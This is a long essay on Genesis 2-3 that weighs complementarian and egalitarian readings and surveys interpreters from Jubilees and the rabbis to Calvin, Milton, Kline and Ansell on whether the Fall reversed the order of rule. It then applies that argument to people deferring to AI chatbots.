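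"Helper" (*ezer*) is just as inconclusive. Elsewhere in the Old Testament God is Israel's helper, so the word does not imply low rank. Ortlund replies that God does subordinate himself, in a sense, when he helps people, as Ortlund does when he helps his children with their homework. But a father helping with homework keeps all his authority, so this reply concedes that a helper can be "subordinate" in that sense and still be in charge. Calling the woman a helper therefore does not show who leads.

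The feminist scholar Phyllis Trible preferred "companion" to "helper", and Hess quotes with approval her description of the woman as "neither subordinate nor superior". David Clines disagreed. Complementarians like to cite him, though he was not one himself. He thought the text was irredeemably patriarchal and saw no reason to obey it on that point. As the Biblical Archaeology Society's *No Promised Land* reports, he thought Eve helps only in having children. But God's stated reason for making a helper is that the man is alone, and children are not mentioned until later. According to an essay in Christianity Today, an ox or a mule would have done if the man had needed someone to take orders, but the woman, unlike any animal, could hold him to the limits God had set. A man with such a helper ought to listen to her, and she failed him in Eden by giving bad advice.

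Trible made the bolder claim that the first human being had no sex until God made the woman, which would remove the argument from order altogether. *Phyllis Trible was an extraordinarily sensitive reader of scripture* (2025) recounts that this made the woman the "culmination" of creation. Hess rejects the idea for lack of evidence. Susan Lanser, as summarized in Patheos' *Did Man or God Create Woman?*, argues that any reader meeting "the man" for the first time would assume he was male. Given these objections, the egalitarian case is better without Trible's claim.

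### What naming does

Complementarians see naming as an act of rule. God names day, night, sky, land and sea in Genesis 1. Gentry notes that these belong to the first three days, and that the man then names creatures that fill the spaces God has named. In doing so, the man imitates his creator's rule. Complementarians argue that if naming the animals shows the man's authority over them, naming the woman shows his authority over her.

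Egalitarians give two incompatible answers. Trible accepted that naming can express authority but denied that the man names the woman in 2:23. The usual Hebrew formula for naming combines the verb "call" with the noun "name". The narrator uses both when the man names the animals and when he names his wife Eve after the sin (3:20), but 2:23 has only the verb. Christianity Today's *Women's Ordination Begins in Genesis 1-3* reviews a book by William Witt, who also hears a "cry of recognition" in 2:23. Working Preacher's *Garden of Eden* adds that God brings the animals to the man "to see what he would name them", but the narrator gives no such purpose when God brings the woman.

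Hess holds instead that naming is discernment, the recognition of what something is, and that readers should find authority in it only where the text says so. *When Adam names the woman, he does not exert authority over her* points out that Genesis often gives the reason for a name, as it does for Eve, who is named as the mother of all living. *Naming Eve*, from the Orthodox Jewish feminist organisation JOFA, retells a rabbinic story in which God asks Adam to name God, and Adam answers "Master". Clines objected that one act can express both discernment and domination. He is right, but this gives the complementarian only a possible meaning of naming.

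Hess's answer creates a difficulty for the whole reversal reading. If naming carries no authority, chapter 2 loses its best-known evidence that human beings rank above the animals, and even the shorter chain has to rest mainly on Genesis 1. Trible's answer avoids this difficulty because it keeps the man's authority over the animals but does not extend it to the woman. Her grammatical argument is narrow, but it matches a real difference in the Hebrew.

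### "He will rule over you"

Genesis first mentions a man ruling a woman in 3:16, after the couple have eaten the fruit, when God tells the woman that her desire will be for her husband and that he will rule over her. CBE International's *Gender Hierarchy in Genesis* (2016) takes this as a description of a broken world, not an instruction. Hess agrees, and argues that the verse no more commands husbands to rule than the next three verses forbid weed killer or command every Israelite man to farm.

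Carol Meyers, who studies the lives of women in ancient Israel, set the verse among the early Israelite farmers of the Canaanite hill country. As Hess summarises her argument, the Hebrew word usually translated "pain" means the toil of farm work, which the woman must do as well as bearing many children. On this reading, the man "predominates" because he can do more of the field work, and he can insist on sex because the tribe needs more workers. Hess accepts Meyers's reading of toil but thinks Meyers softens the verb for "rule" without any parallel to support it.

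Ortlund and Hess largely agree about the woman's "desire". Both compare it with sin's desire for Cain in 4:7 and conclude that she will want to control her husband. They disagree about his response. Hess thinks God is predicting that the husband will dominate her, while Ortlund leaves open whether God predicts this or tells the husband to resume his proper leadership. Gentry translates the clause about desire in the past tense, "your desire was to your husband", and suggests that God is restoring the roles to what they were before the temptation.

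Ortlund's best argument is that the surrounding verses add pain to childbearing and work, which already existed. By the same reasoning, a husband's leadership could be older than the sin and only its harshness new. But Genesis mentions both childbearing (1:28) and work (2:15) before anyone sins, and it does not mention a husband's rule until 3:16. The parallel therefore doesn't show that the husband's leadership came before the sin, which is what Ortlund needs to prove. The longer chain remains a possible inference from chapter 2, but most of its evidence can be explained equally well without rank, and 3:16 counts modestly against it.

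### Whether the shorter chain stands alone

The order of God over people and people over the rest of creation does not depend on man's authority over woman. Hess rejects all ranking of man over woman, yet says that Genesis 1–3 has an explicit hierarchy "between God, people, and creation". Gentry is a complementarian, but he quotes with approval the scholar J. Michael Thigpen, who thinks Adam and Eve both failed in the commission to subdue the earth. In Thigpen's view, they needed to subdue the serpent and, even more, their own desires. God gave the commission in the plural, so the failure belonged to both of them.

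Giving up the longer chain does weaken the evidence that rank was part of the wrong. If the woman and the man are equals, the order of the temptation no longer reverses the created order at every step, and God's complaint that the man listened to his wife no longer concerns rank. The man's own part in the reversal then depends on what "with her" means in 3:6. Ortlund takes it to mean that he stood by and abandoned his post, while Hess takes it to mean that he knew what had happened and fully shared the guilt. If he was there throughout, he went along with an animal just as she did, but if he arrived late, he only took bad advice from an equal.

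The longer chain would explain more of the story, but Genesis never states that man ranks above woman. The shorter chain starts from a ranking that Genesis 1 states outright, but there is less evidence that God condemned anyone for reversing it. Hess calls it ironic that the couple listened to the snake instead of God, but he says the snake was attacking God's authority, not the man's authority over the woman.

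### What each chain implies about AI

If AI belongs under human rule, the shorter chain, which leaves out man's authority over woman, puts it equally below every human being. A woman who defers to a chatbot is at fault in the same way as a man who does. If she passes the advice to her husband, he does not reverse any rank by trusting her, though he may still end up doing what the chatbot recommended.

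Under the longer chain, the wife in the same couple would reverse the order by deferring to the machine, and the husband would also reverse it by deferring to her. He would bear the greater responsibility, since Ortlund holds the head answerable for the partnership's direction. This adds a rule about marriage to the warning about AI but does not strengthen the warning. Only the lowest link, between human beings and what they rule, concerns the machine, and the shorter chain already includes that link. A pastor can therefore use Genesis 3 to warn against deferring to AI without taking a side on male headship.

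Ortlund insists that Adam led because God gave him the role, and that Eve was neither worth less nor morally weaker. On this view, having authority over something does not require being more capable than it, and the warning needs that distinction. The sermon *Dissecting Deception* blurs authority and ability, arguing that God designed men's souls for keeping watch against the serpent and that woman is the "weaker vessel" in soul as well as body. If skill at detecting lies helps decide who should lead, a machine that detects them better than its user has some claim to lead.

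## Evidence from ancient, medieval and early modern readers

Readers have connected the serpent with human rule over the animals since antiquity, but few considered the reversal of rank, in which humans obeyed an animal they were meant to rule, part of the sin. John Calvin did so explicitly in 1554, and John Chrysostom came close in the late fourth century. Philo of Alexandria made a reversal of rank the main fault in the first century, but he took the serpent as a symbol of pleasure, so in his version the lower part of a person overrules the higher. Most other readers mentioned the serpent's low rank for other purposes or treated the animals' revolt as a punishment for the sin.

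### The revolt of the animals

In *Jubilees*, a Jewish retelling of Genesis from the second century BC, God is angry with the woman "because she had listened to the voice of the serpent" and eaten, whereas nobody in Genesis 3 faults her for listening to it. The serpent's rank is not the issue in *Jubilees*, because all the animals in its Eden can talk and a conversation with one is nothing unusual.

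The same charge appears in the *Apocalypse of Moses*, a Greek account of the couple's life after Eden that Anderson translated. Its date is uncertain, and scholars disagree about whether a Jew or a Christian wrote it. God sentences Eve because she hearkened to the serpent and broke the commandment, just as he sentences Adam for hearkening to Eve.

When Adam is dying, Eve and her son Seth set out for paradise to fetch an oil that might ease his pain. On the way a wild beast attacks Seth. Eve asks whether it has forgotten that it is subject to the image of God. The beast answers that this is her own fault, because "the rule of the beasts" began with her, and asks how she could have opened her mouth to eat from the forbidden tree. Seth then orders the beast to leave the image of God alone until Judgment Day. It obeys, but it has already wounded him. *Encounter with the Beast* prints several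 versions of the story in parallel, and in the Latin one the attacker is the serpent itself.

In this ancient story, animals rise against their human rulers, but the beast blames Eve for eating the fruit, not for taking an animal's advice. God likewise tells Adam that the beasts he ruled will rebel because he did not keep the commandment. The rebellion is therefore the penalty, and it fits the crime because a ruler who disobeys God loses the obedience of his own subjects. But it would fit equally well if an angel had tempted the couple. Koning (2022), in *Adam's Animal Farm*, treats the story's attacks as a moral pattern for life outside paradise, where people who do good drive away both the devil and the beasts. Seth's success suggests that human authority over the animals has weakened but not ended.

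Rank is also central to the temptation scene in the *Apocalypse of Moses*. The devil recruits the serpent by asking why it eats Adam's weeds and not the food of paradise. Speaking through the serpent's mouth, he then tells Eve that he is sorry to see her living like the animals. He appeals to the serpent's grievance as a servant and offers Eve a higher place than she has. But neither God nor Eve suggests afterwards that she should have refused because the speaker was a beast.

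### The rabbis' lost servant

The rabbis of the Babylonian Talmud, a collection of law and lore completed around the sixth century, said outright that the commission to rule covered the serpent, which Genesis never does. In the tractate Sanhedrin (59b), they discuss whether God allowed Adam to eat meat. One rabbi has said no, but God gave human beings dominion over fish, birds and creeping things, which might mean the right to eat them. The Talmud answers that dominion meant putting animals to work. It cites a legal puzzle in which a fish and a goat pull a wagon together, and says geese could thresh grain. Creeping things seem useless for work, but the rabbis reply that the verse includes the snake, which could work before God cursed it.

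Rabbi Shimon ben Menasya then laments the loss of the snake as "a great attendant". He says that without the curse, every Jew would have had two fine snakes to send north and south for jewels, and could have harnessed one to carry earth to the garden. Sefaria's *Jewish views on meat* reproduces this passage and also has a saying of Rabbi Shimon ben Elazar. He reasons that since God made the animals to serve him and made him to serve God, he should earn his living without trouble, but his own evil acts have spoiled it.

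The passage about the snake supports the second premise well, because it places the serpent under the dominion of Genesis 1:28. It does not support the fourth, because the rabbis say that human beings lost a useful servant, never that they sinned by obeying one. Sabato (2024), in *Meat from the Heavens*, describes the discussion as a composite of legal and narrative sources and connects it with polemic between Jews and Christians. The discussion is about diet, and the rabbis mention the snake only because they need an example of a creeping thing that could work.

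Other rabbis made human rank depend on conduct. The Hebrew verb for "rule" in Genesis 1:26 sounds like a verb for going down. A comment in Sefaria's *Villains*, based on the ancient rabbinic commentary *Genesis Rabbah*, plays on this similarity to say that a worthy person rules the beasts, but an unworthy one sinks below them and "the beast will rule over him". The Talmud has a similar idea in Sanhedrin 38b, after an account of Adam receiving the command, sinning and leaving Eden, all on his first day. Rami bar Hama adds, in the translation on Sefaria, that a wild animal has power over a person only when that person seems to it like an animal. In both comments the loss of rank follows from sin, but neither identifies the sin as listening to an animal.

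The rabbis came nearer to criticising the couple's choice of adviser when they asked why God never questioned the serpent. According to Sanhedrin 29a, the serpent could have pleaded that people should obey the teacher when a teacher and a pupil disagree, so the couple should have obeyed God. In *Genesis Rabbah* (20:2), God does not let the serpent answer because it would say that God and the serpent had each given the couple a command, and ask why they had followed the serpent's.

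This plea relies on God's rank above the serpent. It presents the serpent as God's pupil, not as the couple's servant, and would work equally well for any adviser below God, including an angel. The plea supports the third premise, that the couple took the serpent's word over God's, but still leaves them responsible for what they did. The Center for Modern Torah Leadership concludes that people sin only when they choose to be persuaded.

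The Talmud uses the plea to explain why a court offers no defence for an inciter, which in biblical law is someone who urges others to worship foreign gods. If the serpent was an inciter in this sense, following its advice was close to idolatry, and the couple had put a creature in God's place. Rashi, the eleventh-century French commentator, accepted the label. But Yeshivat Har Etzion's *The Snake's Sin and Its Punishment* reports that the medieval commentators known as the Tosafists, and Chizkuni after them, found the label difficult, because only someone who incites to idolatry counts as an inciter.

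When the rabbis describe an attempt to overturn the created order, they tend to blame the serpent. In a text translated in hebrewbible.app's *Midrash for Genesis 3:14*, God had planned to make the serpent king over the beasts, but it wanted something that did not belong to it and lost what it had. The translator adds in brackets that it also wanted to reign over man. *Genesis Rabbah* (19:1) draws a similar moral about the serpent's gifts, which made it the most cunning animal and then the most cursed. Rashi, in the translation published by Chabad, says the serpent acted out of desire for Eve, a cruder motive.

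*Genesis Rabbah* also has a story that fits the reversal reading badly. Eve gives the fruit to the cattle, beasts and birds as well as to her husband, and in the version in Headcoverings by Devorah's *Midrash on Bereishit*, all of them obey her except the phoenix. Eve therefore still has authority over nearly all the other animals after following the serpent's advice. Elsewhere in the commentary, in Sefaria's translation of *Bereshit Rabbah*, Rav Aha tells Eve that "the serpent was your serpent and you were Adam's serpent". He is punning on her Hebrew name and an Aramaic word for snake, and he uses "serpent" to mean a tempter, who can have any rank.

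Rank plays no part in a later rabbinic retelling in *Pirkei deRabbi Eliezer*, which the Steinsaltz Center's *Eve and the Serpent* translates. The serpent calls God's command stingy, then touches the tree to show that touching it does not kill. Eve touches it too, sees the angel of death coming, and feeds the fruit to Adam so that God cannot replace her with another wife. The serpent persuades her with an argument and a demonstration, which a human swindler could also have used.

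### Ephrem and Chrysostom

Ephrem the Syrian, a theologian and poet who died in 373, argued from the serpent's low rank that Adam and Eve could not excuse themselves by claiming that a superior mind had outwitted them. In his *Commentary on Genesis* he notes that the serpent was more cunning than the other animals, but that this did not make it as clever as a human being. He reasons that Adam must have been wiser than any of the animals, since he governed them and had named them all.

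But Ephrem thought the sin lay in Adam and Eve's greed. He thought that the tempter's words would have failed without it, and that the tree was beautiful enough to tempt them even if no tempter had come. If they could have committed the same sin with no adviser, the adviser's rank can hardly be essential to it. Ephrem mentions rank again at the sentencing, but there it makes the serpent's offence worse, not the couple's. He explains that God cursed the serpent above the cattle because it had deceived the rulers of the cattle.

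Ephrem does fault one reversal, the one between wife and husband. He imagines Eve hurrying to eat first so that she would become divine before Adam and command the man who was supposed to command her. This is an early version of the longer chain, which ranks man above woman. His reading depends on a motive that Genesis does not give Eve, and in Genesis she shares the fruit with her husband at once.

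Ephrem's argument about wisdom also depends on the couple being cleverer than the serpent, not just higher in authority, because their cleverness is why they should have known better. His reasoning does not apply to an adviser that has less authority than the people it advises but knows more than they do.

John Chrysostom, who preached in Antioch and later became archbishop of Constantinople, argued in Homily 16 of his series on Genesis that Eve should never have talked with the serpent. He thought she should have talked only with the man for whose sake God had made her, and that when the serpent misquoted God's command she should have recognised the trick and turned away. In his view, she threw pearls before swine by telling it the real command. The insult depends partly on the serpent being an animal, but Chrysostom thought the devil was using it as an instrument, and the main faults he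 found were carelessness, trust in the tempter over God, and the ambition to be God's equal.

Chrysostom was more explicit in a sermon on the first letter to Timothy. According to the letter, Adam was not deceived but the woman was, which is puzzling because both ate. Chrysostom explained that being persuaded by a subordinate animal is truly deception, while being persuaded by one's own kind is not. Eve gave way to "an inferior and subject", and Adam to an equal. On this reading, the adviser's rank affects how badly each of them acted, as the fourth premise requires. The angel test used earlier would give a different result for Chrysostom, because yielding to an angel would have been less disgraceful than yielding to a snake.

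The sermon supports only the shorter chain. Chrysostom was defending the letter's ban on women teaching, so he had a strong reason to say that Adam also obeyed someone beneath him. Instead he called Eve Adam's equal. In his Homily 17 on Genesis, God tells Eve that she began as her husband's equal and became subject to him only because she misused that equality, so complementarians cannot cite Chrysostom on this point.

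### Luther and Calvin

The Protestant reformers returned to the question with a stronger interest in what faith is. Martin Luther, lecturing on Genesis in the 1530s and 1540s, took the serpent for a real snake that Satan used. He thought Satan chose Eve because she was weaker, and that Adam would have crushed the snake underfoot and told it to shut up. Luther pictured a man ruling an animal here, but he did not base his account of the sin on that picture. In his comments on 3:1, the fault is unbelief. Satan attacked God's word, and once the couple doubted it, every other sin came easily. This account does not depend on the serpent's rank, since any adviser can raise a doubt.

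Calvin's 1554 commentary contains the clearest premodern statement of the reversal reading. Commenting on 3:1, he argues that the serpent's place among the animals shows how ungrateful the couple were. They knew God had put all the animals under them, yet they let themselves be "led away by one of their own slaves into rebellion against God". Calvin says the sight of any animal should have reminded them of God's authority and generosity, and that they should have punished the one that had turned against its maker. They submitted to it instead, which he calls a violation of all lawful order. He adds that he means an actual serpent, not an allegory.

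Calvin's comment contains all of the first four premises, including the disputed fourth, but he does not call the reversal the root of the sin. On 3:6 he reviews other explanations, such as gluttony and pride, and concludes that the root was unbelief, from which ambition and pride grew. The couple would still have sinned if they had believed an angel over God, but believing one of their own animals made the sin more shameful.

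Calvin's argument is weak where it treats the serpent as a rebel the couple should have punished. They could see that it was an animal, but Genesis does not indicate that they could see it was a rebel, and it gives them no duty to punish one. His claim that they knew the serpent was subject to them is stronger, because God speaks to the man and the woman directly when he gives them dominion over the animals in 1:28. Anyone who reads the first three chapters as one continuous story, as Calvin did, can fairly conclude that they remembered this when the serpent spoke.

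### The reversal inside a person

The allegory that Calvin rejected was much older than his reading. Philo, a Jewish philosopher in Alexandria at the time of Jesus, treated the characters in Eden as parts of the soul. In *On the Creation*, the serpent stands for pleasure, the woman for the senses and the man for the mind. Pleasure charms the senses first and reaches the mind through them, and the mind then becomes "a subject instead of a ruler, a slave instead of a master".

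In his *Allegorical Interpretation*, Philo takes God's charge that the man listened to his wife to mean that the mind listened to the senses. He argues that the better part ought to rule and the worse part ought to obey, so reversing that order is itself the fault. He compares the mind to a charioteer. While the driver holds the reins, the chariot goes where he wants, but when the horses take over they may drag him to disaster.

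In Philo's comparison, the mind needs the senses to learn about the world, as a charioteer needs his horses. Things go wrong when the senses start deciding where to go. The comparison is close to the distinction between reliance and deference, and it suggests how a ruler could listen to a subject without reversing their ranks.

Augustine (354–430), the North African bishop whose theology shaped Western Christianity, developed the same idea in two works. In an early commentary on Genesis written against the Manichees, followers of a rival religion, the serpent stands for the suggestion of a sin, the woman for desire, and the man for reason. On this reading, every sin repeats the scene in Eden, because a thought arises, desire follows, and if reason consents, the person has eaten the fruit. In the same work, Augustine also read the commission to rule as a charge to govern the impulses that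 people share with animals.

In *On the Trinity*, Augustine refined the allegory by dividing reason in two. The man is now the higher reason, which contemplates eternal truth, and the woman is the lower reason, which manages everyday affairs. The serpent is the part of the soul that seeks bodily pleasure, which humans share with beasts. If the lower reason enjoys a forbidden thought but the higher reason refuses to act on it, only the woman has eaten. The person has sinned and needs forgiveness, but the sin is less serious than if the higher reason had also consented and decided to act. Augustine insisted that women have the higher reason too, so every person has all three parts. In the twelfth century, Peter Lombard included the scheme in his *Sentences*, which became the standard theology textbook of the medieval universities.

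The inward version is therefore the oldest and most widely taught form of the view that, in the Fall, the higher failed to rule the lower. But its serpent is part of the person who sins, so it perfectly fits a glutton who has never taken anyone's advice and hardly fits someone who calmly miscalculates and obeys an animal. The idea that reason should govern appetite, along with the image of the charioteer, also comes from Plato, and Philo and Augustine brought it to Genesis. Their authority therefore cannot show that listening to an outside creature was wrong.

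Augustine also explained the actual event without relying on the allegory. In *The City of God*, the first sin is pride, which had secretly turned the couple away from God before they ate. Augustine thought that Adam was not fooled but followed his wife because he could not bear to part from his only companion. The punishment again involves rank, as it does in the *Apocalypse of Moses*. Because the couple refused to obey God, their own bodies stopped obeying them.

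### Milton's two reversals

John Milton drew on most of these ideas in *Paradise Lost* (1667), and he gave the tempter an argument based on human rank. When Eve first explains that one tree is forbidden, the tempter pretends to be amazed and asks whether God has really denied her and Adam the fruit after making them "lords declared of all in earth or air" (IX.656-658). Unlike the serpent in Genesis, Milton's tempter mentions the human commission to rule, to make the prohibition seem an insult to someone of Eve's position.

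Milton's serpent claims that eating the fruit gave it reason and speech, and asks whether God would keep from human beings what is open to a beast. It argues that if the fruit has raised an animal to the human level, it should raise a human being to the level of the gods. Eve is persuaded and wonders why such food should be reserved for animals. She takes an animal's advice while thinking about how far she ranks above animals. Reminding the couple of their office would not have protected them, because the tempter appealed to that office to tempt them.

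In Paradise Lost, when the Son of God comes to judge the couple, his rebuke to Adam centres on an explicit charge that Adam reversed their rank (X.145-156). He asks whether Eve was Adam's God, "that her thou didst obey" before God's own voice, or was made his guide or superior. He says that Adam gave up the place where God set him above his wife, that her beauty was meant to win his love and not his subjection, and that ruling was Adam's part. This is the most emphatic version of the longer chain.

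It is also the only reversal that the judge condemns. He asks Eve what she has done, she answers that the serpent beguiled her, and he passes sentence without mentioning obedience to a beast. The tempter had already spoken of her lordship, so Milton could easily have made the judge use that speech against her. Milton does include the inward reversal, in which sensual appetite has seized power over reason, when the couple begin to quarrel (IX.1127-1131). *Paradise Lost* is therefore strong evidence that a reversal of rank was a familiar explanation of the Fall in the seventeenth century, but weak evidence that obedience to an animal was.

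### What long use can prove

The reversal reading is much older than the debate about AI. Calvin stated it almost five centuries ago, and Chrysostom used its main idea more than a thousand years before him. Because neither was arguing about technology, the modern version is harder to dismiss as a convenient reading invented to criticise machines.

The long use of this reading is much weaker evidence of what the writer of Genesis 3 meant. These interpreters treated Genesis as one book, usually attributed to Moses, and so read the serpent's story with the commission to rule already in mind. They had no reason to ask whether the writer of the Eden story knew about the commission. Their work confirms that canonical reading can lead naturally to the reversal, but it cannot answer the objection from source criticism.

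These readers are not all independent witnesses. Augustine learned from Ambrose of Milan, who borrowed heavily from Philo, and Luther, Calvin and Milton all knew Augustine well. Several early readers also believed things about the scene that almost nobody would now defend, such as that the snake had hands and feet. In *Jubilees* and the *Apocalypse of Moses*, God blames Eve for listening to the serpent, which shows that ancient readers found this charge natural but also draws attention to its absence from Genesis.

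Readers who asked what the basic sin was usually named something other than obedience to a creature: greed for Ephrem, pride for Augustine, unbelief for Luther and Calvin. Chrysostom and Calvin mention the serpent's low rank, but as something that makes the offence worse, not as its source. They support a modest form of the fourth premise, in which the couple's sin was distrust or disobedience of God, and taking a subject animal's word over his made it more disgraceful.

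## Modern theological arguments: failed guardianship and rule lost to technology

Calvin thought that obeying an animal made the couple's sin more shameful. In recent decades, several evangelical scholars have gone further and argued that God had made Adam a royal priest in Eden, and that dealing with the serpent was part of his job. On this account, the couple failed before they touched the fruit, because they let the serpent stay and listened to it. If they are right, the fourth premise has stronger support than Calvin gave it, because the reversal of rank is an offence in itself.

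### A priest and king who let the serpent stay

Meredith Kline, an American Old Testament scholar who died in 2007, gives the most elaborate version of this argument. In *Prologue, Lecture 20*, Kline (2012) reasons that Eden was God's holy mountain and that a holy place needs a priest to keep out anything that would defile it. He finds this duty in God's charge to guard the garden (2:15), and notes that God did not later post the cherubim there to do gardening.

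Kline takes the name of the tree of the knowledge of good and evil as notice that Adam's duty to guard the garden would soon require him to judge Satan. He bases this on other parts of the Bible, where kings and judges tell good from evil when they reach a verdict. Solomon asks God for this ability in 1 Kings 3:9.

Kline (2012), in *Prologue, Lecture 21*, says that Adam should have faced Satan down, condemned him and handed him over to God, and that the last judgment would have taken place at the start of history. God would then have made Adam permanently unable to sin, with the tree of life as the seal, and Adam's descendants would have spread out from the garden to fill the earth.

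According to Kline, the couple had broken all their main obligations before either of them ate. They let Satan bypass the husband's authority by approaching the wife first, and they let an animal act as "the equal or even the superior to man". They also welcomed an enemy into a holy place, which Kline considers their worst failure. He calls eating the fruit an anticlimax. Kline lists the reversal of rank between human and animal as a separate failure, which even Calvin did not do.

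G. K. Beale, a New Testament scholar, reaches a similar conclusion by reading the two creation chapters together. In an essay in the online magazine RPM (2015), he starts from the comparison with kings' statues that von Rad also drew, and treats the order to work and guard the garden as the first stage of the commission to rule. Adam was to keep the garden clean and orderly and extend its borders until it covered the earth. Beale therefore sees guarding the garden and ruling the animals as the same task, which Adam failed when he let in "a foul snake" and allowed it to rule over him.

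Beale has some ancient support for joining the chapters. A damaged text from the Dead Sea Scrolls describes God making Adam in his image in Eden to rule, and adds that "he guarded". Some Jews were therefore combining the commission with the garden about two thousand years ago, though this does not show that the writer of Genesis 2 had the commission in mind.

In a later book, quoted in Christ Over All's *The Deceitful Snake in Genesis 3*, Beale says that Adam should have killed the serpent, and that it came to rule the couple "by persuading them with deceptive words". Beale has to base this rule on persuasion because the serpent never gives an order. But persuasion amounts to rule only if the listener stops judging the advice for himself. A minister who talks a king into a bad war does not become king if the king still weighs what he is told. The woman looks the tree over before she eats,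 so she may still have been judging for herself.

Alexander (2022), in *From Paradise to the Promised Land*, separates two duties that Beale merges. He says the man and the woman should have expelled the serpent as priests and exercised authority over it as rulers, yet "on this occasion they obey one of the animals". In his view, this overturned the order of creation and betrayed the God who had set it up. He assigns both duties to the woman as well as the man, whereas Kline and Beale mostly describe Adam as the guard.

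Alexander also thinks the couple's authority over the earth then passed to the serpent, and they became its subjects. This idea is hard to find in Genesis, where God puts the serpent on its belly in the dust and, after the flood, makes every animal afraid of human beings. It has better support in the New Testament, where Jesus calls Satan the prince of this world (John 12:31).

Stephen Dempster, a Canadian Old Testament scholar, makes his argument without appealing to the priesthood. He summarises his 2003 book *Dominion and Dynasty* in *Interview with Stephen Dempster on Old Testament Theology*, conducted by Naselli. In his account, God gave human beings a king's authority over the earth, and they lost it "when they rebelled against God by listening to the Serpent". The world fell under the serpent's rule, and God promised a human descendant who would dethrone the serpent and put humanity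 back in charge. Dempster thinks this is why the Old Testament is so concerned with land and family trees, since restoring human rule requires a territory and an heir to the throne.

### Whether Eden had a priest

The priestly half of the argument is weaker. Daniel Block, quoted in Exegesis and Theology (2016), accepts that Eden resembles Israel's later sanctuaries but thinks his colleagues have drawn the inference backwards. The duties of Israel's priests may recall Adam's work in the garden, but it does not follow that Adam was a priest. Alexander reports Block's dissent and concedes that there is little evidence of God living in Eden at this stage.

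Beale counts about ten other places where "work" and "guard" together refer to Israelites serving God and keeping his word, and only five where they refer to priests. The pair would therefore suit any obedient Israelite, and its connection to the priesthood is looser than Chapman claimed when she said that it always describes Levites.

Some conservative critics are less patient than Block. SharperIron's *The Creation Narrative* finds Beale's work erudite but full of speculation presented as settled, including his description of the forbidden tree as a "judgment tree". Another SharperIron article accuses Alexander of "parallel-o-mania". The complaint about the tree has some force. The tree's name may well refer to a judge's work, but God tells the man not to eat from it and does not tell him to judge anyone there.

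God's questions afterwards are also about the eating, not about letting the serpent in. This counts against Kline's view that the eating was an anticlimax, because on that view God spent the whole hearing on the least serious offence.

If the couple were not priests, they had no duty to expel the serpent, but they could still be at fault for obeying an animal. Most of the reversal reading therefore survives. Alexander's second charge and all of Dempster's summary depend on the commission to rule, and neither requires Eden to be a temple.

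### An animal, Satan or a heavenly being

The two charges also depend on different views of what the serpent was. Failing to guard the garden is a serious charge if the serpent was an intruder, as a fallen angel would have been. An ordinary snake had every right to be in Eden, because God made the animals and himself brought them to the man. But if the serpent was a fallen angel, the charge of obeying a subordinate is harder to sustain, because the commission to rule covers fish, birds and land animals and does not mention angels.

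Kline brings both charges by holding that Satan spoke through a real snake, which Satan chose because its winding movement suited his methods. The main evidence that Satan was involved is Revelation 12:9, which calls the devil "that ancient serpent". Andy Naselli, whose book Christ Over All excerpts, thinks Christians must find Satan in Eden because of this verse, but he leaves open whether Satan entered a snake or turned himself into something like one. The author of Revelation wrote many centuries after Genesis and does not explain the connection. Alexander is more cautious. He calls the serpent "clearly no ordinary animal" because it opposes God's rule, but notes that nobody in Genesis 3 identifies it as Satan.

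If Satan did speak through a snake, the couple obeyed a being far more powerful than themselves, but they saw an animal. People are usually to blame for what they had reason to know, and Genesis gives no sign that the couple saw through the disguise, so they still reversed the order of rank. The disguise is a bigger problem for Kline's other charge, because Adam could hardly condemn Satan without recognising him. Kline would have to answer that the tree had put Adam on his guard.

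A few interpreters take the serpent to be a rebel from God's heavenly court rather than an animal. Isaiah's seraphim, the winged attendants at God's throne, share their name with the venomous snakes that bite the Israelites in the desert, and Egyptian craftsmen put winged cobras on a pharaoh's throne. A heavenly origin would explain how the serpent can talk and why it claims to know God's motives. But the Hebrew of 3:1 and 3:14 favours an ordinary animal. If the heavenly reading were right, the reversal reading would fail, because the couple would have taken bad advice from a being above them.

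### Ansell's good serpent

Ansell (2001), in *The Call of Wisdom/The Voice of the Serpent*, thinks there was no villain in the garden. He reads the biblical canon in order, so that Genesis 1 and 2 explain Genesis 3 before any later book does. When the serpent appears, God has just called everything he made very good. The Bible describes no rebellion in heaven before Eden, and the poems in Isaiah 14 and Ezekiel 28 that Christians often cite for one mock human kings. Ansell concludes that the serpent is what the narrator calls it, the wisest of the wild animals. He translates *arum* as "wise" because the word is usually praise in Proverbs.

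In Ansell's reading, the serpent asks a good question and tells the truth, and the couple do nothing wrong by talking with it. Their mistake is treating it as an authority independent of God. Ansell compares this to the man listening to his wife, which is wrong only because he is no longer listening to God.

Ansell calls this idolatry. When people give a created thing the loyalty they owe to God, it gains power over them, and they end up serving what they were supposed to govern. His best example is another snake, the bronze one Moses makes at God's command. Israelites who look at it recover from snakebite (Numbers 21). Centuries later people are burning incense to it, so King Hezekiah smashes it (2 Kings 18:4). There was nothing wrong with the bronze snake until people worshipped it. Because it was manufactured, it is a closer precedent for a machine than any animal is.

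On Ansell's view, the serpent becomes a source of temptation only through human disobedience, and Satan emerges later. In Job, "the Satan" is a hostile prosecutor who still has a place in God's court, and by the New Testament he is God's outright enemy. Ansell reads these as stages in which human idolatry has twisted part of creation. He says that, as far as he knows, this interpretation is new.

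Ansell's view that the serpent is innocent is hard to accept. The serpent contradicts God's warning, and God curses it as soon as the woman says it tricked her. Ansell replies that she was shifting the blame, and that God does not question the serpent because it had no malice to uncover. But God may also have skipped the questions because the serpent had no defence.

Ansell's account of the couple's fault does not depend on the serpent being innocent, however, and it is more plausible than Kline's. Kline thinks they were at fault as soon as they let an animal talk to them as an equal. Ansell thinks a ruler may listen to a subject, and the Bible has a case where a person should have listened to an animal. In Numbers 22, the prophet Balaam beats his donkey for turning aside from an angel that she can see and he cannot, and the angel tells him that she saved his life.

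### Office without superior ability

The serpent was more capable than the couple in at least one respect, because it knew what the fruit would do and they did not. Kline's Satan is more capable in nearly every respect. If ability gave a creature the right to direct others, such a creature would have had some claim to direct the couple. The reversal reading therefore has to base authority on office, a position that God assigned and that a cleverer creature cannot take away.

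Kline (2007), in *Two Adams, Two Covenants of Works*, says that God "appointed" human beings to their status over the rest of creation. God later put the nations under Nebuchadnezzar, the king of Babylon, in much the same way (Jeremiah 27), and Jeremiah does not suggest that Nebuchadnezzar had earned this by being wise or good. In his lecture, Kline also makes Adam a judge "even of superhuman beings, of angels". Adam would then be like a sentry, who can turn away a general who has no pass even though the general outranks him.

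Irenaeus, a second-century bishop of Lyon, had already described something similar. In his *Demonstration of the Apostolic Preaching*, God makes Adam lord of the earth and of the servants he has placed in it. The servants are fully grown, but Adam is still a child. He has the rank of lord but must still grow into the ability it requires, and the tempter easily deceives him.

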